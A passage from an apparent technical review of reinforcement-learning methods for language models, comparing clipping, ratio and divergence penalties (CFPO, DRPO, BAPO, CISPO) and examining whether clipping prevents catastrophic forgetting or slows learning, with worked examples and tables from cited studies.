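In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) apply the quadratic penalty from Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) to language models. The penalty pulls ratios back instead of only cutting off their gradients, as clipping does. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and varied the number of passes over each batch. GRPO learned faster at first but became unstable at around eight passes and collapsed in most settings by 16. Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) started more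 slowly but caught up. Among the models without prior instruction training, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter ones broke down under CFPO at 16 passes, while the 3-billion-parameter one never did.

The two methods had similar accuracy on harder mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CFPO did worse with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, which more often left answers unfinished or switched to another language.

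In preference training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on six general tests fell from 60.3% to 53.1% with clipping and to 57.7% with CFPO. With clipping, the model's answers also grew longer and longer during training. CFPO's reward rose more gradually, so part of its advantage may come from slower optimisation.

CFPO still measures distance by the ratio, so a small change in a rare token's probability can produce a very large gradient. When a sample's ratio has moved in the direction its advantage favours, the penalty multiplies the sample's ordinary gradient by 1 − |r − 1|/ε. For the token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, r is 100, so with ε = 0.2 the factor is −494. The gradient is then 494 times its ordinary size and pushes the token's probability back down.

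*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, published in June 2026, introduces DRPO, which replaces |r − 1| with the absolute change in probability. With a limit of 0.2, the factor for the same token is 1 − 0.0099/0.2 ≈ 0.95. DRPO keeps DPPO's limit, but it pulls a token's probability back when the change exceeds that limit, whereas DPPO only discards the token's gradient.

The paper also criticises adding a KL or TV penalty to the objective, because a penalty can measure the right distance and still have the wrong gradient. For a single sampled token, the gradient of a KL penalty again depends on the ratio, and the gradient of a TV penalty depends only on whether the ratio is above or below 1. Both penalties did worse than DRPO.

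Across six settings, GRPO and SPO were often unstable, especially when the software used low-precision numbers for speed. DPPO was stable but sometimes learned more slowly than DRPO. Training with no limit worked well in some settings but lost accuracy in three. In one, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 25% to 17%. A variant that applied DRPO's penalty only beyond DPPO's limit did about as well as full DRPO, so most of the benefit comes from pulling back tokens that pass the limit.

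*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises DPPO for using one threshold at every position in an answer. Li and colleagues admit the same limitation in BandPO, since a routine grammatical word and a decisive step in an argument probably need different limits. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO improves only the distance test and still uses the sampled token's ratio to judge whether an update moves the policy further away.

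### Independent tests and laboratory practice

Almost all of this evidence comes from teams testing their own methods, and none of the papers compares DPPO, TROLL and BandPO with one another. The June 2026 critique shares four authors with the DPPO paper, so the two are not independent. BandPO is the closest to an outside check on DPPO, since a different team found gains from practically the same KL limit. Results for the ratio penalty conflict. CFPO was more stable than GRPO in tests by Çağatan and colleagues, but SPO, which uses the same penalty, was often unstable in the June 2026 tests. The June 2026 tests included mixture-of-experts models and low-precision software, which make extreme ratios more likely.

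Some laboratories have also moved beyond plain clipping. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, the developers of Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model, used a method that penalises distance from a previous policy. Yu and colleagues credit Ling Team, which trains trillion-parameter reasoning models, with two rules for discarding tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating and training programs. The 2025 rule measures this difference with the ratio of the two probabilities, and the 2026 rule uses the binary KL divergence, which DPPO also uses.

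## Whether clipping prevents catastrophic forgetting

People who say clipping prevents catastrophic forgetting may mean one of three harms. A single bad update can wreck the policy. Performance on the trained task can collapse, sometimes after a long period of success. Or the model can lose abilities outside that task, as when a language model gets better at arithmetic and worse at following instructions. Only this third harm is catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. Clipping protects well against a single bad update but unreliably against collapse, and there is little evidence that it preserves other abilities.

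### A single bad update

Most of the evidence for clipping concerns bad updates. In the earlier example, five unclipped gradient steps raised a rare action's probability from 1% to over 99.9%, while clipping stopped it at about 1.5%. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) reports a test on three simulated robots in which only PPO's clip range changed. Each score averages three runs of one million time steps.

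| Clip range | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,726 | 1,544 | 503 |
| 0.2 | 1,568 | 932 | 316 |
| 0.3 | 1,165 | 894 | 201 |
| 0.5 | 1,068 | 462 | 68 |

Every increase in the clip range lowered the score. According to the paper, this happens because a wider range lets the policy overshoot further on each pass over the batch, and the overshoots add up. With three runs per setting, chance could explain some of the smaller differences, and 0.2 did better than 0.1 in the 2017 comparison by Schulman and colleagues. But the score dropped sharply between 0.1 and 0.5 on all three robots. The scores measure only performance on the task being trained, so they cannot show whether a narrow clip range preserves anything else.

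### Collapse on the trained task

Clipping should prevent most collapses caused by a single oversized update, but a collapse can also build up slowly. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, using standard networks and clip ranges of 0.1 for the games and 0.2 for the robots. They varied the number of passes over each batch and ran every setting five times. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots.

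More passes made PPO collapse earlier, but on the game Phoenix it also collapsed with the usual four passes once training had run for 200 million steps. The team kept the learning rate constant, and lowering it during training might have delayed the collapse.

The cause lay in the last hidden layer of the policy network, whose activity summarises the current situation. Moalla and colleagues measured the layer's "feature rank", the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in that activity, and found that it tended to fall during training. In the Atari games that collapsed, nearly all the layer's neurons became inactive, and the network chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation.

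Clipping cannot stop this, because updates for other situations can still push a sample's ratio past its limit. The problem is worst when the rank is very low, because the network then represents all situations in nearly the same way, and an update for one moves the policy in all of them. In the Atari runs, the ratios furthest below the lower limit appeared around the collapse. By then the network had lost much of its ability to learn, so new batches did not repair the damage.

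The team then added a penalty on changes in the hidden layer's inputs relative to the old policy. With this penalty, none of the 15 runs on Phoenix or the 15 on another game, NameThisGame, collapsed. By contrast, steadily increasing the clip range ε did not make the collapse consistently faster or slower. The networks were small and lacked the normalisation layers that language models use, so language models may not fail in the same way. They can, however, collapse when training keeps lowering the probability of tokens from bad answers.

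### Small updates and other abilities

The best argument that clipping protects against forgetting starts from the fact that a network stores all its abilities in the same parameters, so an update for a new task can disturb an old one. Many policies can solve the new task, and some are much closer to the original model than others. A model that learns from its own recent answers and changes only a little on each batch will probably settle on one of the closer policies and keep more of its earlier abilities.

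In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image classifier on a new task and compared each gradient step with the direction that increases error on an old task. Steps that changed the policy more, measured by KL divergence, tended to point more in that direction. This correlation gives some support to the idea that larger policy changes cause more forgetting, but it doesn't establish that clipping the larger steps would have preserved the old task.

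### Drift over many iterations

The main objection is that clipping measures distance from the old policy, which PPO replaces at every iteration. Suppose a language model asks for clarification with a probability of 0.9 when a request is ambiguous, and the first token of its answer decides whether it does. The reward favours answering at once. If the ratio of that first token falls to 0.8 in each iteration and never below, the probability after n iterations is

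0.9 × 0.8ⁿ

The probability that the model asks for clarification is 0.72 after one iteration, 0.29 after five and 0.10 after ten. After 21 iterations it is 0.008, so the model has almost stopped asking, although no probability ratio fell below the lower clipping limit.

Keeping every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 would not help much. The alternatives to asking start with a combined probability of 0.1, which could grow by at most 20% per iteration. This slows the change at first, but the probability of asking would still fall below 0.01 in 27 iterations. With a clip range of 0.1 and only the lower limit enforced, that would take 43 iterations. A run on a simulated robot can have about 490 iterations, so a narrower range delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

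This is a worst case, because every batch has to push the policy in the same direction. Random errors in the advantages push it both ways and partly cancel, and most ratios in language-model training stay well inside the clipping interval. But a consistent difference in reward pushes the policy the same way each time. Clipping can slow such a change but doesn't limit how far the policy eventually moves.

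### Situations missing from the batch

Clipping also applies only to sampled actions. When a model trains on mathematics problems, its batches contain no requests for French translations, so PPO has no ratios for French text to clip. The updates still change the parameters that the model uses for French.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes a form of forgetting called the "state coverage gap". It occurs when a policy already acts well in some situations but must pass through unfamiliar ones to reach them. Early fine-tuning updates come from the unfamiliar situations and can erase the existing skill before the policy can use it. The paper shows that this can happen in an environment with only two states. Clipping doesn't help later either, because when the policy reaches the situations it used to handle well, the old policy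 in PPO's objective is a recent version that has already lost the skill.

Forgetting can also occur within the trained subject. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual prompts while models trained with GRPO on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Under standard GRPO, the models could no longer solve some prompts they had solved earlier. Replay, which adds earlier successful answers back into training, reduced these losses and preserved more of the problems that the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Unlike clipping, replay brings the missing situations back into the batch.

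### The KL penalty to the reference policy

A KL penalty can limit the total drift because it measures distance from the reference policy, which normally stays fixed. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the objective as

expected reward − β × KL(current policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence here is an average over answers from the current policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original probability ratio, however long training lasts.

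In the clarification example, suppose the reward is 0 for asking and 1 for answering at once. The table shows the probability of asking under the best policy for several values of β.

| β | Probability of asking | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.00000002 | almost 1 |

The last column shows the penalty's main drawback. A penalty strong enough to preserve the old behaviour also prevents most of the improvement, because it discourages changes whether or not the engineers want them. The software must also keep the reference model available and run it on every answer. In the usual set-up the penalty covers only the training prompts, so, like clipping, it does not directly limit changes to French translations.

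In practice, weak penalties seem to make little difference to forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained models using GRPO both with a penalty of β = 0.05 and without one. The two versions had a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on sequences of visual tasks and also found that removing the penalty from GRPO caused no large drop in performance. One possible reason is that a penalty with β = 0.05 allows almost complete change when the rewards differ by 1, as the table shows. These results don't rule out an effect from a much stronger penalty.

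### Distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning often causes little forgetting even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each method they trained many models with different settings, so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

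The language models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their ability on unrelated tests, including common-sense reasoning, factual knowledge and programming. Those trained with SFT improved on the new task but lost substantial ability on the old ones. The difference was largest in mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the team used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It had already learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even number counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so many different policies could be perfect. The team then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

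The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation, and the same curve fitted both reinforcement learning and SFT. Total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the training method matters apart from this distance. For the digits, they worked out which correct labels would keep the model as close as possible to its starting point. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels produced by a model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

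A small example shows why SFT usually moves the model further. Suppose a model answers "2 + 2" with "4" 30% of the time, with "four" 10% of the time and wrongly otherwise. The closest policy that is always right keeps the 3:1 ratio, so it answers "4" 75% of the time and "four" 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. If the SFT teacher always writes "four", the model ends up with a KL divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, although it is no more accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised policy gradient converges to the closest perfect policy when answers are either right or wrong, but their proof makes assumptions about the set of possible policies that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

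None of this evidence isolates the effect of clipping. The language-model runs made only one or two passes over each batch, and the robot runs used REINFORCE, which has no ratio to clip. The study also left out algorithms that train on their own data after it has become stale, which is where clipping matters most.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also links distance to forgetting, using a different kind of experiment. It fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. The models' safety and helpfulness scores fell as their KL divergence from the original model grew. Larger models lost less, but Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so size may not reliably protect against forgetting.

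A low KL divergence on the new task is a useful sign but not a guarantee. A guarantee requires a measurement on the old task, as in a bound from *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026). For rewards between 0 and 1, it gives

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ √(½ × H × D)

Here H is the length of an answer in tokens and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With 500 tokens, the success rate can fall by at most 16 percentage points if D = 0.0001, and by at most 50 if D = 0.001. Clipping during training on mathematics problems does not limit D on translation.

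### Learning from the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues looked for the part of reinforcement learning that reduces forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number puzzle Countdown. They tested each model on the other two tasks, and also on competition mathematics and two sets of safety questions. In the table, the first number is the change on the trained task and the second is the average change on the others, both in percentage points. SFT used answers from a larger Llama model.

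| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
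| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

GRPO preserved the other abilities almost completely in five of the six cases. It did so without clipping, because the software updated the model immediately after generating each group of answers. Clipping therefore cannot explain why these models forgot so little.

The other components of GRPO don't explain its low forgetting either. Removing the KL penalty usually changed little. REINFORCE, which had no advantage estimate in this experiment, learned less than GRPO in most cases but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main cause is on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a separate test on chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from good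 and bad answers by other models behaved like SFT.

When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the starting model had generated once, the models forgot a great deal. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, forgetting was mild or absent, even though the model kept changing during the pass. Clipping might therefore reduce forgetting indirectly. If it keeps the policy near the one that generated the batch, several gradient steps on that batch remain close to on-policy training. Neither team tested this.

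On-policy data also doesn't always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues simulated old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves, and trained a policy to learn the new one. When the policy was a single curve, it lost more of the old knowledge under the objective that corresponds to reinforcement learning than under the one that corresponds to SFT (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 is a complete loss). The reinforcement learning objective left the old knowledge largely intact when the policy had a separate curve for each task, but it began to cause forgetting there too as the new task moved further from anything the policy already did.

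*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. It finds that KL-regularised reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old behaviour if the old and new behaviours overlap very little. The analysis assumes that the training target explicitly includes the old behaviour, but a real reward for solving mathematics problems does not measure whether the model can still use French.

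### When KL divergence is a poor guide

Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL divergence from the starting model predicts forgetting in their own runs, and found a moderate correlation of 0.52. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general knowledge, SFT on the starting model's own answers gave a KL divergence of 3.0 and lowered scores on other tasks by 14.0 points. SFT on the larger model's answers gave a KL divergence of 9.2 but lowered those scores by only 11.9 points. GRPO on Countdown gave a KL divergence of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, although comparisons between tasks are less reliable because answers can differ in length.

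Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either reinforcement learning (RL) or SFT, and identified the "circuit" of attention heads that most affected which answer the model gave. Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. The RL model still used about 68% of them and the SFT model 52%. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger.

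This is evidence that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting, but it doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on tests of old abilities, while *RL's Razor* measured it on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so it may have restored parts of the circuit rather than preserved them. They found the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the surviving heads may not be the ones that support the old abilities. They tested only one model.

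Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, show how SFT can cause forgetting even if every example is correct. Their October 2026 study uses a simple linear classifier with two classes of answers. Each class contains several wordings of the same answer, such as "4" and "four", and the reward depends only on the class. In reinforcement learning, the weights for each wording change by

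step size × probability of the wording × (reward − average reward) × features of the prompt

If all wordings in a class start with equal probability, they receive equal updates and remain equally likely. SFT also teaches the model which wording the teacher prefers, and the model associates this preference with features typical of the new task's prompts. On an old prompt with similar features, the preference for one wording can outweigh the evidence for the correct class.

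Liang and colleagues prove that if a classifier starts with no errors and no preferred wordings, reinforcement learning on a second task keeps the error on both tasks at zero. SFT causes errors on both if the second task's prompts have a nonzero average and the teacher's preference is stronger in one class than in the other. The proof for reinforcement learning assumes exact gradients and a perfectly accurate reward. In practice, a model samples only a few answers, and each update favours the wordings in those samples. The study's updates contain no clipping, so here too the protection comes from rewarding the model's own answers regardless of style.

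### Experiments that change the clip range

A direct test of premise 4 would have to vary only the clip range and measure what the model forgets. Two studies of small networks come close to this.

In *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019) trained simulated robots on pairs of similar tasks, switching between the two every million time steps for 20 million steps in total. They tested clipped PPO with several clip ranges, and PPO with fixed and adaptive penalties on KL divergence from the old policy. On the hardest pair, a humanoid with either small or large legs, none of these versions learned both tasks. Kaplanis and colleagues describe PPO as preventing forgetting only "at a very short timescale".

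Their own method also keeps the policy close to older versions of itself. It adds a chain of seven hidden networks, each slower to change than the one before, and penalises the KL divergence between neighbours. The penalty that holds the slowest network in place is 16,384 times as strong as the one on the network that acts. With this chain, the humanoid kept improving on both tasks. Shortening the longest timescale hurt performance much more than using fewer networks to cover the same range. This fits the drift argument, since a limit on distance from only the latest policy cannot preserve a skill from a million steps ago.

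Kaplanis and colleagues also trained simulated ants to wrestle against copies of themselves, then matched each final policy against its earlier versions. Clipped PPO's results varied widely, with signs that it had forgotten how to beat some earlier versions. The new method beat nearly all of its earlier versions. Most settings had only three runs, so small differences mean little, but the failure on the humanoid pair was clear.

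The other study, *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021), is more favorable to clipping. It trained PPO on sequences of tasks and, in one experiment, raised the clip range from 0.1 to 3.0. At 3.0, the lower limit has no effect because a ratio cannot be negative, and a good action can reach four times its old probability before clipping stops its gradient. The paper concludes that PPO's usual limit slows learning on a single task but helps to maintain performance across many tasks in sequence. This is the closest thing to direct support for premise 4. But the experiment used a simple environment, where the policy must balance a pole on a cart, and it compared a narrow range with almost no clipping, so it can't show whether 0.1 protects old skills better than 0.2 or 0.3.

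Nobody appears to have tested directly whether clipping prevents forgetting in a language model. In the closest experiment, preference training by Çağatan and colleagues, the model's general abilities fell further with clipping than with a quadratic penalty. A proper test would train the same model with several clip ranges, take many gradient steps per batch so that clipping has an effect, and compare lost abilities at equal scores on the new task. If the scores differed, a narrow clip range could seem to prevent forgetting only because the model had learned less.

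## What clipping costs in learning speed

A narrow clip range usually makes a policy learn less from each gradient step. In Premise 5, this slower learning is the tradeoff for stability. But engineers also measure learning speed per sample (a robot's time step or a language model's answer) and per hour of computing. Clipping can reduce learning speed by one of these three measures while increasing it by another.

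### Gradient steps, samples and hours

Clipping only removes gradients, so it tends to reduce the gain per gradient step. In the two-action example, clipping kept the probability of the lucky sample's action at 0.64 instead of 0.84. If the action were as good as the sample suggested, clipping would prevent more than half of the improvement. Clipping depends on the ratio and the sign of the advantage estimate, and neither indicates whether the estimate is accurate.

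Clipping can increase the gain per sample because it makes reusing a batch safer. The robot runs by Schulman and colleagues took 320 gradient steps on each batch instead of one, so they could gain more from the same data even if each step achieved less. A stricter limit can raise the gain per sample further, as Truly PPO did on Walker2d. But reuse has limits. In tests by Çağatan and colleagues, GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch.

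The gain per hour depends on how long it takes to collect the data. Suppose that generating a batch of answers takes an hour and one pass over it takes another. A second pass lengthens the iteration from two hours to three, so it pays off only if it brings more than half of the first pass's improvement. In general, the second pass has to bring more than this share of it:

training time / (generation time + training time)

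If generation takes 90% of the time, a second pass over the same data needs to bring only a tenth of the first one's improvement to be worth running. Clipping can therefore save many more hours when data is slow to collect than when it is quick. Clipped samples also use computing time without contributing to the policy update, since the software must run the network on a token before it can calculate the ratio.

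### Why rare good actions learn slowest

Suppose every ratio stopped exactly at the upper limit. After n iterations, a good action that started at probability p would have a probability of at most

p × (1 + ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.2, an action's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in four iterations, but rising from 0.01 to 0.9 takes 25. The table shows how many iterations it takes to reach 0.9 under several upper clipping limits.

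| Upper limit | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.01 | Starting at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 | 48 | 96 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 25 | 50 |
| 1.28 | 3 | 19 | 37 |
| 1.32 | 3 | 17 | 33 |

Because the limit applies to the ratio, a rare action gains very little probability at first. The action that starts at 0.01 takes about half of its 25 iterations to reach 0.1.

Rare actions also appear in few batches. If a language model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, fewer than 8% of groups of eight answers will contain it. The other groups provide no evidence that the answer is good, so real training can take far longer than 25 iterations.

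A rare action's probability can also grow much faster, because ratios often overshoot the limit and because the action gains probability when others lose it. Suppose there are only two actions, a good one with probability 0.01 and a bad one with probability 0.99. Gradient steps on the bad action can lower its probability to 0.792, where its ratio reaches 0.8. The good action's probability then rises to 0.208, about 20 times its old value, in a single iteration. The effect is weaker if the freed probability spreads over many actions. If the bad action starts at 0.80, the good one at 0.01, and others share 0.19, lowering the bad action to 0.64 raises the good one only to about 0.018, assuming all the remaining actions grow in proportion.

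### How clipping reduces exploration

A policy explores by sometimes taking actions it does not currently favour. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With two actions, entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 if one has a probability of 0.99. In an entropy collapse, the policy becomes almost deterministic, so its batches no longer contain the rare actions it could learn something new from.

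*BAPO* derives an approximate formula for how one gradient step changes entropy:

change in entropy ≈ −step size × covariance of (log probability, A · X)

The covariance is taken over the policy's tokens. X is 1 if a token still has a gradient and 0 if clipping has removed it. Entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are also the ones with high probabilities, and rises when they are the improbable ones. The effect of a single token therefore depends on both:

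| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Good (A > 0) | lowers entropy | raises entropy |
| Bad (A < 0) | raises entropy | lowers entropy |

Clipping mostly removes gradients from the right-hand column, because extreme ratios occur mainly in rare tokens. The upper limit blocks updates that would raise entropy by making rare good tokens more likely, while the lower limit blocks updates that would lower entropy by making rare bad tokens even less likely. The loss of exploration therefore comes from the upper limit. This loss can compound, because a good token that stays rare appears in few later batches.

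*BAPO* reports an experiment that fits this account. Raising the upper limit improved performance and countered the fall in entropy. Relaxing the lower limit worsened performance and made entropy fall faster.

### Raising the upper limit

The simplest remedy is to give the two limits different values. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and raises the upper one to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher. In the calculation above, this reduces the number of iterations from 25 to 19. In the BandPO experiments, it improved GRPO's scores for three of the four models.

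In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined which models benefit. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using PPO's clipped objective without a value function. Each batch contained eight answers to each of 128 questions. At both sizes, they compared the base model, which had only been pretrained, with the "aligned" model, which Alibaba had trained further.

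Raising the upper limit had little effect on the base models' entropy and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Only about 0.3% of tokens were clipped in these runs, so a higher limit could affect few tokens. With the aligned models, raising the limit slowed the fall in entropy and consistently improved accuracy.

The team then tried upper limits from 1.20 to 1.32 on the aligned models. The smaller model did better with every increase, while the larger one did best at 1.28. Liu and colleagues suggest that a "scaling law" may relate the limit to the performance of small models, which is a strong term for a trend in one model over a narrow range of settings. Reinforcement learning improved the aligned models by only about 2% in the study's baseline runs, so the choice of limit probably matters less than these rankings suggest.

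The clip range also changed which words lost their gradients. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, clipping mainly affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument. At 1.28, fewer tokens were clipped, and most were common function words and punctuation, such as "is", "the" and the comma. It is plausible, then, that clipping at 1.2 discourages new lines of reasoning, but the counts do not show that the model would have reasoned better with those gradients.

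### Limits that change during training

Raising the upper clipping limit lets more tokens with positive advantages contribute to the update, but it doesn't change how tokens with negative advantages are clipped. In the training runs that *BAPO* analyses, tokens with negative advantages outnumbered the others and contributed more to the objective. One reason is that models write longer answers to hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. Another is that they get most questions wrong early in training.

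BAPO therefore sets both limits anew for every update to get at least a minimum share of the objective from good tokens. It starts both limits low and raises the upper one in small steps, which restores the gradients of more good tokens. If the upper limit reaches its maximum and the share is still too small, BAPO raises the lower limit, so that bad tokens lose their gradients sooner.

For example, suppose good tokens contribute 30 units and bad ones 70, and the target share for good tokens is 40%. Raising the upper limit to its maximum adds 10 units from good tokens, which brings their share to 40/110, or 36%. Raising the lower limit then removes 10 units from bad tokens, which brings the share to 40/100, or 40%.

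With a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, BAPO outperformed both ordinary clipping and Clip-Higher at every level of staleness tested. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO scored 87.1 on AIME 2024 and 80.0 on AIME 2025, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting. The comparison with o3-mini is weak evidence about clipping because the two models differ in much more than their clip range, so the comparison across levels of staleness is better evidence.

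The method in *BAPO* replaces two settings with seven, although the paper presents it as a way to avoid tuning the limits by hand. An engineer has to choose a minimum and a maximum for each limit, two step sizes and the target share.

### Removing the limits for rare tokens

Qi and colleagues tested directly whether clipping rare tokens slows learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems using GRPO with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28, then removed clipping only for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, the training reward rose much faster. Most of the tokens clipped under the original limits had probabilities below about 0.15, so the change removed a large part of the clipping.

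To find out which limit was responsible, the team removed them separately for tokens below 0.1:

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Learning speed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | little improvement | stayed high |
| Lower | much faster at first, then reward fell | collapsed |
| Both | fast and stable | no collapse reported |

The effects on entropy match the table of good and bad tokens above. Removing the upper limit allows updates that raise entropy, and removing the lower limit allows updates that reduce it. When both limits are removed, the two effects partly cancel.

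Most of the early gain in speed came from letting the policy move further away from rare bad tokens, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the lower limit matters more for efficiency. This is surprising, because removing the upper limit should have helped most if clipping slowed learning mainly by limiting how fast rare good tokens became more likely. The weak effect of the upper limit agrees with the base-model results of Liu and colleagues, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base is also a base model. The baseline already had an upper limit of 1.28, which may have recovered some of the speed.

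*BAPO* found that relaxing the lower limit for every token made performance worse, whereas Qi and colleagues saw an early gain from removing it only for rare tokens. Despite this apparent contradiction, both experiments ended in a loss of entropy.

Restricting the change to rare tokens also makes it safer. A token with an old probability below 0.1 can lose at most 0.1 of probability mass in an iteration, so it cannot cause the falls of 0.5 or more that ruined training in the same team's stability test. Much heavier reuse may bring another danger, since *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* traced a collapse to tokens whose ratios had fallen below 0.0001. The relaxation experiment used one small model and measured reward during training, so it is good evidence about speed but weak evidence about the final quality of a larger model.

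### Keeping every gradient

CISPO goes further and removes no gradients at all. Each token contributes

min(r, cap) · A · ∇ log π

where training treats the capped ratio as a fixed weight. With a cap of 3, a good token with a ratio of 1.5 keeps a weight of 1.5, and one with a ratio of 100 gets a weight of 3. PPO with ε = 0.2 would give both of them zero.

The earlier example of a good sample with an advantage of +4 shows how much clipping affects learning speed. The action starts at a probability of 0.01, and training takes ten gradient steps with a step size of 0.1.

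| Rule | Probability after 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| CISPO, cap of 3 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| No cap or clipping | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

CISPO's cap limits the size of each step but not the total change, so CISPO learns almost as much from the sample as the unclipped objective does, though less abruptly. This speeds up learning a lot if the action really is good, but if the sample was lucky, the policy now takes an ordinary action 84% of the time because of that one sample.

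CISPO also does not protect against repeated penalties. When a bad token's ratio falls below 0.8, CISPO keeps lowering the token's probability, with a weight that shrinks along with the ratio. Qi and colleagues had traced the collapse of an unclipped policy gradient to large drops like these, and CISPO collapsed in the same test. In their larger experiments, it also collapsed on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model when the training program did not reuse the generating program's choice of experts.

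Other teams have used CISPO successfully at large scale. The Chinese company MiniMax introduced it in 2025 to train its M1 reasoning model, and the ScaleRL study included it in its recommended training recipe that year. Software may explain the different results. Both teams computed the network's final layer in higher precision, which reduces the mismatch between the generating and training programs. In the runs by Qi and colleagues, this mismatch grew until performance collapsed. Their stability test also kept reusing a small set of problems, which strains an algorithm more than a large supply of new ones does.

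CISPO's record therefore does not establish whether language models need clipping during training. GRPO, which does clip, also collapsed in one of the large experiments by Qi and colleagues.

### Convergence proofs and the clip range

Mathematicians have also studied whether PPO converges and how the clip range affects its speed. Most of the proofs concern stationary points, which are policies where the gradient of expected reward is zero. In these proofs, a faster rate means that the squared length of this gradient shrinks sooner.

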